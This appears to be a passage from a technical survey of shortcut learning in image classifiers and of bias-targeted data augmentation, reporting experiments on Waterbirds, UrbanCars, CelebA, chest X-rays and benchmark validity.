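Before any editing, the model correctly classifies a bird with only the watermark reversed, because the shape and background together outweigh the watermark. Once the edits randomize the background, only the shape opposes the watermark. The total falls from 2.47 to −0.47, and the model misclassifies the bird even though the watermark's weight hasn't changed.

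Randomizing an attribute that agrees with the label lowers the total by that attribute's weight. This turns a correct answer into a mistake exactly when the total was positive but no larger than the weight. Here the total was 2.47 and the weight was 2.94, so the answer becomes wrong.

The worst group can't get worse in this model. It consists of images in which every remaining shortcut is reversed, so its total is

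core weight − sum of the weights of all remaining shortcuts.

Randomizing another attribute removes one of the subtracted weights and raises the total. In the example, the lowest total rises from −3.41 to −0.47 when the edits randomize the background, and to 1.73 when they randomize both attributes. However, the worst group remains misclassified in each of the first three rows, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero and shows neither the improvement in the total nor the new errors in another group. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of attributes.

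By the same formula, randomizing only some of the shortcuts is enough to get every group right if the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. If the watermark agreed with the label only 80% of the time, its weight would be 1.39, less than the bird's 1.73. Randomizing only the background would then be enough, whereas the model would still make errors on reversed backgrounds if only the watermark were randomized. Starting with the strongest shortcut minimizes the number of edits.

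The max-margin version of the model follows the same rule, but with the squared size of each feature instead of its log-odds. In 99.4% of 19,200 simulated cases of the log-odds version with three shortcuts, the rule correctly predicted whether a group would improve, worsen or stay the same.

### Tests with two, four and eight shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on the cat and dog pictures with four added shortcuts, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of the 16 possible sets of edits, then measured each model's accuracy on all 16 combinations of reversed and unreversed shortcuts.

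Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.0% with no shortcuts randomized, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The model predicts this sudden rise. Using the animals alone gives an accuracy of only about 73%, so even one remaining shortcut usually outweighs them. The main exception was the colour tint, one of the weaker shortcuts. When it was the only one left, worst-group accuracy reached 22.1%.

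Individual groups also changed largely as predicted. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the edits randomized a shortcut that had agreed with the label but left another reversed. Of all the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

The predictions failed in two ways. Groups that should have stayed the same lost an average of 8.5 points, mostly because the last remaining shortcut was randomized. Worst-group accuracy also fell significantly in two of the 32 steps that added one more edit. Both falls were less than a point, at accuracies near zero, and the average total for the worst group rose in every step.

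In a second experiment, which added four more shortcuts, training a network against some shortcuts did not teach it to ignore the rest. Randomizing the first four lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on images in which at least one of the other four, and none of the first four, was reversed. Of the 15 groups of such images, 11 became significantly worse and none improved. The remaining four groups each had only one reversed shortcut, which the other three could still outweigh. Worst-group accuracy was zero before and after, so it would not have shown the decline.

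The strongest evidence that targeted edits can cause the effect on realistic images is a new version of Waterbirds. Its composites combine real birds and backgrounds with a watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK". The background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. A ResNet-50 had the following accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Randomized in training | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
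|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Randomizing the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images with a reversed watermark, and randomizing the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on images with a reversed background. Worst-group accuracy still rose with every edit, from 66.5% with neither to 98.2% with both. The 98.2% is the average of the lowest group accuracy in each run, so it is slightly below every average in the bottom row. Every change of at least one point that was consistent across runs was in the predicted direction.

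Average weights do not predict the size of these changes. On average, the bird influenced this network more than the background and watermark combined, so by the simple rule the network should have classified every group correctly even before editing. The errors occur on birds that are harder to recognize than average. For photographs like these, the rule predicts only which groups will improve or worsen.

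The effect also appears in larger networks. In a fine-tuned CLIP model, randomizing the background lowered accuracy on reversed watermarks from 98.4% to 94.8%. Across six pretrained networks of different sizes, worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% to 85.4% with standard training, and randomizing both attributes raised it to between 97.1% and 99.4%. Larger networks relied less on the shortcuts, but none avoided them entirely.

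In deep networks, removing one shortcut can also increase the network's actual reliance on another, which the log-odds model does not predict. In the Waterbirds experiment, randomizing the background increased the watermark's measured influence from 2.6 to 3.3, and randomizing the watermark increased the background's from 4.4 to 5.0. In one of the cat and dog runs, the network began to rely on the faint grating, which it had hardly used before, once the edits had randomized the other three shortcuts. This fits the finding by Shen and colleagues that features compete during training, since removing one predictive feature leaves more training signal for the others.

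### Finding the next shortcut

Because a new shortcut can emerge after training, one round of testing may not be enough. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, applies each candidate edit to held-out images and measures how much the network's total changes. It keeps the edits that have a larger effect than harmless edits such as mirroring, then trains a new network with all the kept attributes randomized. It tests the remaining candidates on that network and stops when none stands out.

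Counting changed predictions can miss a shortcut when other shortcuts support the same prediction, so it matters to measure the total. In the linear example, reversing the watermark on an ordinary image lowers the total from 6.87 to 2.47 without changing the prediction. With eight shortcuts on the cat and dog pictures, randomizing any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the standard network's predictions. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the test based on totals found all eight in every run. The networks resulting from the test based on totals reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy.

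The basic procedure chooses among edits that someone has supplied. A variant, MD-PEEL, compares images that the network misclassifies or barely gets right with those it classifies most confidently, then proposes edits to whatever differs, such as the kind of background. A generative model can make these edits, but exact edits give better results. UrbanCars has exact edits for the background and the companion object, and MD-PEEL selected both. Alavi trained a single ordinary network with both randomized in every image. Its ordinary accuracy was 97.0%, and its accuracy on images with both attributes reversed was one point higher. With standard training in the same setup, accuracy on those images was 61.4 points lower than ordinary accuracy. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1%. No method in this comparison used group labels to choose the edited network.

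This result is somewhat better than the Last Layer Ensemble's loss of 5.9 points with both attributes reversed, though the training schedules differ. It suggests that separate last layers are unnecessary when all the edits can be applied to the same image. In the linear model, a layer trained on images with only the background randomized still relies on the object, and vice versa, while randomizing both at once removes both shortcuts.

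### Reducing several shortcuts without naming them

An edit can target a shortcut only if a person or a program such as MD-PEEL has identified it. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for transformers that needs neither edits nor bias types. The method trains two copies of the same network, one after the other.

The first copy learns to be less overconfident, since shortcuts often lead to confident mistakes. Its loss is

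λ Σ (pₖ − yₖ)² − Σ yₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and λ sets the strength of the added squared term. The second copy learns from the correct labels and from the first copy's predictions. During training, the method hides a random 10% of the image patches from its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each patch contributes. This discourages the network from relying on one fixed region. A further loss keeps its attention to the remaining patches close to the first copy's, so that it doesn't simply switch to another strong shortcut. A final step adjusts the second copy's probabilities to match how often it is right.

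Zhao and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-9 photographs with added watermarks. Each class had its own word, such as "Copyright" or "Private", in varying sizes, colours and positions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a large vision transformer. The second row shows the best result in each column from nine methods, including CutMix, JTT and *Learning from Failure*.

| Training | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both random |
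|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Best of the other methods | 98.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MiMu, first copy only | 97.5 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| MiMu | 97.8 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.7 |

MiMu improved accuracy on all three kinds of altered image by 3.1 to 6.8 points, while none of the nine other methods gained more than 0.6 points on any of them. The adjusted loss and the training of the second copy contributed about equally. The first copy alone provided most of the gain, as did the full procedure without the adjusted loss, which reached 79.7%, 79.9% and 78.1% on the three kinds of image. On 200 ImageNet classes with web addresses as watermarks, the full method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0% on random backgrounds, and from 38.2% to 42.1% on drawings and other renditions with misleading watermarks.

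The remaining losses are large, about 19 points when both the background and watermark are random. None of the nine other methods edited images to target a known shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how MiMu compares with bias-type augmentation. A developer who knows about the watermark could randomize it, and might then use a method like MiMu against shortcuts that remain unknown.

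## When an edit misses the attribute or changes the object

Randomizing a watermark or a background helps only if the edit changes that attribute and leaves the core feature alone. An image generator prompted to move a duck from a lake to a forest may paint another lake instead, which leaves the shortcut in the training images. It may also redraw the duck as something closer to a pigeon, so the model trains on a landbird labelled "waterbird". Some attributes can't be edited cleanly because they share pixels with the core feature. Changing a person's gender in a portrait, for example, tends to change the hair, and hair colour is the label in CelebA.

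### Edits that leave the attribute in place

Alavi compared exact and generated edits on the same benchmarks. In both cases, MD-PEEL, which searches the network's mistakes for shortcuts, selected what to randomize. The exact edits came from a ready-made library that contained the right operations, such as swapping the background. For the generated edits, diffusion models repainted part of the picture while a mask protected the object, and a vision-language model acted as the validator. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the best result from several methods that use group labels.

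| Benchmark | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 89.6 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 86.9 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, hard | 55.1 | – | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 34.1 | – | 46.5 | 44.1 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | – | 42.8 | 89.9 |

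Generated edits achieved about 30% of the gain from exact edits on Waterbirds and 70% on UrbanCars, where the result varied from 64.8% to 76.8% between runs. The usual problem was that the shortcut remained in the image after the edit. Depending on the dataset and the kind of edit, only 14 to 43% of accepted edits changed the true background. This range slightly understates the editor's ability, because some edits were meant to do something else, such as add a sailboat. Damaged objects do not explain the smaller gains, since only one of about 6,900 accepted test edits on the first three benchmarks altered the bird or car.

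The validator missed many of these failures. In a pilot on Waterbirds where every edit was meant to change the background, it accepted 92.5% of the pictures, but a detector trained on known backgrounds found the requested background in only 53% of those. Watermarks were even harder to edit, and none of three editors added or removed one in more than 9% of attempts.

In the linear model, a missed edit has the same effect as an unedited image. Suppose the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the program requests the opposite background for half the images. If the editor carries out 40% of these requests, agreement falls to 77% and the background has a weight of 1.21. If it carries out only 14%, agreement is 88.7% and the weight is 2.06. Bird shape, if it agrees with the label 85% of the time, has a weight of 1.73, so the model still follows the background when the two disagree.

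### How many false accepts a model can tolerate

A false accept does more damage than a missed edit, because it teaches the model that the core feature is unreliable. Alavi's formula gives the share of false accepts at which a linear model starts to misclassify a group. Let p be the probability that the core feature agrees with the label, and δ the share of accepted edits in which the object has changed class but kept its label. After editing, the core feature agrees with the label with probability

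p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1).

The core feature's weight is the log-odds of this probability. To classify every group correctly, it must exceed R, the total log-odds of the shortcuts that the edits leave in place. Solving for δ gives the tolerance

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ) converts a weight back into a probability. With one remaining shortcut, σ(R) is simply the probability that it agrees with the label.

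When one class is more common than the other, the model also learns to favour it, so the formula needs a correction. If the rarer class makes up a share π of the images, R increases by log((1 − π)/π). The table applies the formula with and without this correction to a core feature that is right 97% of the time.

| Shortcuts left in place | σ(R), equal classes | Tolerance, equal classes | Tolerance, rarer class 21% |
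|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Watermark, 90% agreement | 90% | 7.4% | None |
| Background, 95% agreement | 95% | 2.1% | None |
| Both | 99.4% | None | None |

"None" in the tolerance columns means even a perfect validator would not be enough. When the minority is 21% and the watermark is left in place, the watermark and the preference for the common class together slightly outweigh the core feature.

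The formula assumes unlimited data, edits to every image, and errors that do not depend on the label or the shortcuts. In simulations that met these conditions, the observed threshold was within one percentage point of the predicted one. With three of five shortcuts randomized, editing only half the images reduced the tolerance from 24% to 6%, because the model then also gave some weight to the edited shortcuts.

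Alavi tested false accepts on the watermarked version of Waterbirds. The edits randomized the background in every training image but left the watermark unchanged. In 5% of the edits, a bird of the other class replaced the original, but the label stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. On test images where only the bird indicated the other class, the share of answers that matched the bird's class fell from 90% to 18%.

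With both attributes randomized, the network tolerated more errors, but at 20% false accepts and above it gave every image the more common label. Alavi had predicted tolerances of 10% with the watermark left in place and 50% with full coverage, assuming equal classes and a core feature that is always right. Correcting for a 21% minority lowers these to 3% and 21%, which match the points where accuracy collapsed. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The cat and dog pictures showed no sharp threshold. With all four shortcuts randomized, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% as false accepts rose to 30%.

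The damage from a false accept also depends on the training method. Suppose every genuine training image has a watermark that agrees with its label, and the model no longer gives the background any weight. A false accept might be a woodpecker with the label "waterbird" and the waterbirds' watermark. The model can't distinguish it from a genuine woodpecker with a reversed watermark, so fitting the false accept means misclassifying that woodpecker at test. In a simulation of this case, one false accept among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights can prevent this by letting the model leave a few examples unfitted. One genuine exception in the training data also restores some weight to the bird.

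False accepts do more harm when the loss rewards equal predictions before and after an edit. If an accepted edit replaced a duck with a woodpecker, the loss rewards the model for making the same prediction for both. With both attributes randomized and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this loss and 96.9% without it.

Strict filtering matters less for some tasks. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) trained models to match images with text, using edited image-caption pairs. Training on only the pairs that human annotators had labelled correctly gave about the same performance as training on all of them. But the tests covered general retrieval and did not measure accuracy with a shortcut reversed.

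### Validators that an optimizer can exploit

An automatic validator can accept a large share of bad edits. When InstructPix2Pix edited pictures without a mask to protect the object, it repainted the object in 75 to 81% of them. Of the pictures the validator accepted, between 38.5% (Waterbirds with watermarks) and 81.4% (UrbanCars) had an altered object. Using the mask to paste the original object back reduced this share to zero in the samples tested, so the mask was a better safeguard than the validator.

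Alavi also tested a method that needs no list of edits. A small network, the adversary, learns to alter images so that the classifier's prediction changes. An altered image is accepted only if CLIP, the validator, still assigns the correct label a probability of at least 50%. The classifier then trains on the accepted images.

On the cat and dog pictures, the adversary erased the animals. Its accepted edits replaced 70 to 99% of the image with nearly the same striped pattern. CLIP compared only the labels "cat" and "dog", and it often gave the correct one a probability of 53 to 60% even though neither animal was visible. CLIP accepted 79% of the candidate edits that altered the cat or dog and 92% of those that altered the bird. Removing the object is an easy way to change a prediction, so rewarding the adversary for changing predictions led it towards edits that CLIP wrongly accepted.

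Even with a perfect validator, the method did not work. On ordinary Waterbirds, the adversary found no useful edit, although an exact background swap changed 13% of the standard network's predictions. The method's penalty on large edits may be part of the reason, but on the watermarked version the adversary found no background swap even without the penalty. With CLIP as the validator, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.2%, practically the same as with standard training.

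### Auditing the validator and certifying the network

An audit estimates how many false accepts got past the validator. Alavi's PEEL procedure checks a random sample of 50 accepted edits of each type, such as background swaps. From the number of bad edits, it calculates an upper limit for the false-accept rate with 95% confidence, and it discards the edit type if the limit is above 15%. If none of the 50 edits is bad, the limit b is the rate at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

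(1 − b)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so b = 5.8%.

Four bad edits are enough for rejection. In the Waterbirds test with watermarks, the audit rejected the edit that swapped birds, and PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 85.6% without the audit.

Fifty edits may be too few when some shortcuts remain. Finding no errors in 50 edits can confirm that the false-accept rate is below 7.4%, but confirming that it is below 3% takes 99. Alavi's audits were also automatic, using the known composition of the images where possible and a second model elsewhere. The second model may miss the same errors as the first.

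The audit also feeds into a *certificate*, an upper limit on the network's error on validly edited images. Apart from allowances for sample size, the limit is

error on ordinary images + c / (1 − b),

where c is the share of accepted edits that change the network's prediction. With several edit types, the certificate uses the largest value of the second term. For example, if the network misclassifies 2% of ordinary images, background swaps change 3% of its predictions and b is 10%, the limit is 2 + 3/0.9 = 5.3%. The division by 1 − b is necessary because the false accepts might all have left the prediction unchanged, which would hide a higher rate among the valid edits.

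The certificate held in all 20 cases on Waterbirds with watermarks, but it was loose, giving limits of 7.8 to 8.9% where the measured error was 1.6 to 1.8%. It also requires images and audit results that were not used to choose the edits or train the network.

The guarantee does not limit the error for groups in which a shortcut is reversed, so it cannot replace worst-group accuracy. It also does not cover shortcuts missing from the list of edits, or combinations of edits. In one simulation, adding the terms for two single edits gave an apparent error limit of 52%, but applying both edits together produced an error of 100%. The guarantee also requires that the validator's decisions not depend on the image's content. When a simulated validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the certificate failed in 98% of trials.

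### Attributes that share pixels with the core feature

Good edits are hard to make on CelebA, so an audit can only discard bad ones. In the first run, MD-PEEL identified gender as a likely shortcut, but the audit judged that 11 of 33 edits had changed the hair colour or the person. It therefore rejected the gender edit and kept two others, which added or removed beards and sports stadiums. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. Alavi suspects that the beard edits affected the part of the face that also shows the hair. In the other two runs, the audit rejected every edit and the procedure returned the standard network.

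Training a generator on the biased data does not easily solve this. Reddy and colleagues point out that generative models have difficulty separating features that occur together because of a confounder. If nearly all the blond people in a collection are women, the generator has few examples from which to learn hair color separately from gender. They add that a user does not need to separate every attribute, since intervening on a few can be enough.

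One of these few attributes can be the core feature. Diffusion Driven Balancing, for example, repaints the hair and changes the label, so it does not need a way to edit gender.

### Changing only part of the core feature

Edits that change both the core feature and the label can teach a model to ignore core features that were not edited. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) studies this weakness in text. Its main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" implies that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. Every other word in the pair appears with both labels, so the model learns to look only at the verb and may miss the contradiction in "three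 children are eating".

The number of children is also a core feature, but the edits have made it look spurious. Joshi and He prove that in a linear model with equally strong core and spurious features, such edits can be worse than no augmentation. This happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core features' total signal, measured by the squared size of its average.

In one set of experiments, training on examples with inserted words, rather than the same amount of unedited text, raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered it on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. In a task with yes-or-no questions, however, training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented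 Data* (2020), had found that edited text helped no more than the same amount of ordinary text and could make models less robust.

The same could happen with birds. If a generator turned ducks into woodpeckers by changing only the beak, webbed feet would appear with both labels, so the classifier would learn to ignore them. Repainting the whole bird avoids this.

### Linked variables in medical images

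Medical images make clean edits harder because disease, age and anatomy affect one another. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied this with chest X-rays in which the label was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They compared three ways of setting the other variables when a generator changes one of them:

- **Deterministic** edits keep all the others fixed. Adding fluid leaves the lung volume unchanged, although fluid normally compresses the lungs.
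- **Undirected** edits adjust the others to match correlations in the data. Adding fluid shrinks the lungs but also makes the patient look older, because older patients have effusions more often.
- **Causal** edits follow a diagram of causes and effects. Adding fluid shrinks the lungs and leaves the age alone.

None of the three editing methods changed only the intended attribute. When they edited lung volume, the deterministic and causal methods wrongly switched the effusion status in about 30% of images, and the undirected method did so in 56%. When they edited the effusion, the undirected method shifted apparent age by an average of 9.7 years, while the other two shifted it by less than four.

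The age shift can strengthen another shortcut. On X-rays from a second collection, the performance gap between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points without augmentation, 7.7 with undirected edits, 6.7 with causal edits and 6.2 with deterministic edits. Causal edits depend on a correct causal diagram. On coloured digits with known causes, reversing its arrows made the causal method perform only as well as the worse of the other two methods in each test.

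Ibrahim and colleagues then made sex a shortcut by training mostly on images of healthy men and of women with effusions. For each real image, the generator made one that went against this correlation. The table shows the causal method's AUC when all training images had labels. AUC is the probability, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a random patient with an effusion above a random healthy one, so chance is 50.

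| Training images that follow the link with sex | Real images only | With edited images added | With entirely new images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 84.3 | 83.1 |
| 100% | 50.3 | 52.7 | 51.8 |

The gains were small and inconsistent, and the deterministic and undirected methods gave similar results. Augmentation helped more when few images had labels. With labels for 20% of the images and an 80% link, causal edits raised the AUC from 85.0 to 89.3.

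Augmentation barely helped when every training image followed the link between sex and effusion. The generator's training data included no men with an effusion, so it had no examples that separated signs of disease from sex differences in anatomy. Traces that distinguish generated images from real ones may have added to the problem. If all real men are healthy and all generated men are ill, a classifier can predict the label perfectly from sex and image source.

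### Training data without counterexamples

A dataset with no exceptions to the bias cannot show which feature defines the label. But Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* that the biased images still contain the core feature, so an algorithm can find it by removing what a network learns most easily.

They built three datasets in which the shortcut always agrees with the label: digits with one colour per class, CIFAR-10 photographs with a small patch in the class's colour, and CIFAR-10 photographs with a red patch whose position gives the class. Their method trains four networks:

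1. A first classifier learns the shortcut in the ordinary way.
2. An encoder learns to represent everything in the image that the first classifier does not use.
3. A decoder combines the two kinds of information into new images. One of its outputs tries to leave the final classifier as unsure as possible, while keeping what the encoder found.
4. The final classifier trains on the original images and on these altered ones.

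To make the final classifier unsure, the decoder minimizes

−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where N is the number of classes and pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. The value is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so the decoder has to remove whatever still reveals the class. A separate loss keeps the altered image close to one with an average shortcut, such as a digit in the average of all the colours. This prevents the decoder from erasing the whole picture, as Alavi's adversary did.

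The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of a standard network trained and tested on the original images without shortcuts.

| Dataset | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | Duboudin and colleagues | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 18.8 | 9.8 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| Coloured patch | 10.3 | 10.2 | 78.9 | 77.4 |
| Patch position | 10.0 | 10.6 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
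| BAR photographs | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.4 | – |

*Learning from Failure* gives more weight to exceptions, but the artificial datasets contained none. Duboudin and colleagues also tested their method without the loss that makes the classifier unsure. Accuracy on the patch-position images fell from 67.3% to 17.3%, because the decoder only replaced the red patch with a brown one in the same place.

The artificial tests are easier than a reversed shortcut, because the test digits all had the average colour and none had the colour of another class. The final classifier also trained on the original digits, whose colours always matched their class, so it might still follow a misleading colour. On BAR's photographs of actions, the method gained about five points over standard training and did no better than *Learning from Failure*. In those photographs, the features a network learns most easily probably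 mix the action with its setting, which are harder to separate than a digit and its colour.

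## From artificial confounds to natural photographs

The method by Duboudin and colleagues helped far more on coloured digits than on BAR's photographs. Most of the evidence for bias-type augmentation comes from confounds that researchers pasted, painted or generated. A developer with ordinary photographs needs to know whether the method that performs best on such a dataset will also perform best on theirs, and whether a network whose predictions are unaffected by a rendered lake will also be unaffected by a real one.

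### Do the same methods win on every benchmark?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods on eight benchmarks, six with images and two with text. It began with the worst-group accuracies published in SubpopBench, a 2023 comparison. In those results, DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced images, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, the photographs sorted by context. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks correlated negatively. The scores varied about equally on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement isn't due to one benchmark having become too easy.

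Bell and colleagues then trained the networks themselves and checked whether each benchmark had three properties:

- **ERM failure.** Standard training should do worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of accuracy between groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between methods.
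- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they defined a measure of how much the spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network after standard training, and M_RW is the same network trained with more weight on images from small groups. K is positive if M_RW gives the correct labels a higher probability than M_ERM does, and close to zero if reweighting makes no difference. A benchmark's convergent validity is the rate at which its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows.

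The mutual information between label and background would be a simpler measure, but it ignores how easily a network can detect the bird or the background. When Bell and colleagues covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, the mutual information stayed the same but K fell. When they covered the birds instead, K rose because the background was then more useful to the network relative to the bird.

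The table shows the image benchmarks, with Colored MNIST added.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR | 87.8 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | CBLoss | 75.1 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA | 87.0 |
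| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | ReSample | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT | 78.2 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – | Focal | 37.8 |

LISA blends pairs of training images, and most of the other winners change how often each image is sampled or how heavily it is weighted. None of the winners edits an attribute of a known type. LISA also replaced DFR as the winner on Waterbirds, so the ranking of the best methods can change even on the same benchmark.

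ImageNet-9 failed all three tests, but this does not discredit the background gap. SubpopBench uses the original photographs and has no labels for their backgrounds, so its groups are the nine classes. The background gap is the difference between results on two sets of composites, and measuring it requires no background labels.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer calculate K for a new dataset and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. On eight datasets, they compared this with two simpler rules, which choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Using the closest benchmark gave the best result on four datasets and tied for best on another. On MetaShift it did clearly worse, with 72.3% compared with 80.0% for the rule that averages over valid benchmarks.

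One of the eight was Dollar Street, which has household photographs of 42 kinds of object from around the world, grouped by geographic region. Its worst-group accuracy was 58.7% with the method that did best across all benchmarks, 58.8% with the method that did best across the valid ones, and 59.3% with the method that did best on the closest benchmark, NICO++. A gain of 0.6 points is too small to show that the procedure works on natural photographs. K was also low for Dollar Street, which suggests that the poor accuracy in some regions has causes other than a shortcut. Calculating K requires group labels, so a developer who knows only the bias type cannot use it.

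Comparisons from 2026 show similar reversals. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 15.8 points over standard training, but lowered it by 7.2 points on Spawrious's hard one-to-one task and by 12.2 on its hard many-to-many task. DFR needs images that break the correlation, and the many-to-many training sets have none. In Alavi's tests, ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method, gained 68.5 points on UrbanCars and 37.6 on CelebA but nothing on Spawrious. Background swapping was more consistent in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, where it beat standard training on every task except one that was already easy. However, every confound in those tests was a background, and all the images were composites or generated.

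Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test conditions from eight datasets. Many of the pairs combined several changes, such as a spurious correlation and a new style of image. Methods that helped with one kind of change tended to help with others, and simple augmentations did best overall on both synthetic and real datasets.

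This seems to conflict with Roder and Schweighofer's finding that colour jitter, Mixup and CutMix together lowered worst-group accuracy on the easiest Spawrious task from 89.1% to 31.6%, but the two studies measured different things. A general-purpose augmentation can improve average results over many kinds of change and still strengthen a background shortcut, which would lower worst-group accuracy on a background benchmark.

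### Training on rendered backgrounds, testing on photographs

A more direct test is to train on edited images and measure accuracy on unedited photographs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* applies the same methods to Waterbirds, whose test images are composites, and to two sets of natural photographs, so the results can be compared. The table shows the percentage-point gain in worst-group accuracy over standard training. The second row gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background, calculated from the number of training images in each group.

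| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++, foxes and wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | Composites | Photographs | Photographs |
| Background-only rule, training set (%) | 95 | 100 | 63 |
| Standard training, worst group (%) | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Four generated backgrounds | +21.7 | +20.4 | +12.5 |
| Decompose-and-Compose | +21.6 | +17.0 | +10.0 |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | +17.6 | +16.9 | +6.0 |
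| DFR | +21.5 | +11.5 | +12.4 |
| Group DRO | +20.8 | +5.8 | +1.2 |
| LISA | +18.4 | −1.5 | +7.0 |

The first three methods create new images. Decompose-and-Compose, from 2024, recombines parts of the training images to create them. All three improved accuracy on natural photographs, but by less than on Waterbirds. With the four generated backgrounds, accuracy also improved in surroundings that the prompts had not described: shelves in MetaShift, and autumn and dim light for the foxes and wolves.

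Gains on Waterbirds poorly predicted gains on MetaShift. Four of the six methods gained between 20.8 and 21.7 points on Waterbirds, but the same four gained between 5.8 and 20.4 on MetaShift. Group DRO lost most of its advantage on MetaShift, where the training data had no exceptions to the confound for it to reweight.

DFR matched the generated backgrounds on the foxes and wolves, but it retrains on validation images, which come from the same conditions as the test images. It therefore learned from real photographs of foxes in autumn. DFR placed second-worst on NICO++ in SubpopBench, which seems to contradict this result, but the two tests share little beyond the source of the photographs, since this one uses two classes instead of the full set. This test is also small, with only 113 images in its smallest test group, and the result for generated backgrounds had a standard deviation of 3.8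 points over three runs.

The fox and wolf example also shows that a gain on natural photographs need not come from removing a shortcut. Always answering "wolf" is right for 55% of the training images, and using the background raises this only to 63%, so the background is a weak shortcut. The generated images may have helped mainly by showing each animal in more varied surroundings.

For other edits, the difference between rendered and natural tests is larger. Painted styles helped Li and colleagues' network almost twice as much on photographs in a painted style as on real renditions such as drawings. ForAug, by Nauen and colleagues, helped a ResNet-50 much more on composites with random backgrounds than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ordinary photographs usually show objects in their usual settings, so a network gains less on them from no longer relying on the background. The gain can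 be larger on difficult photographs, as it was for ViT-B on ImageNet-A.

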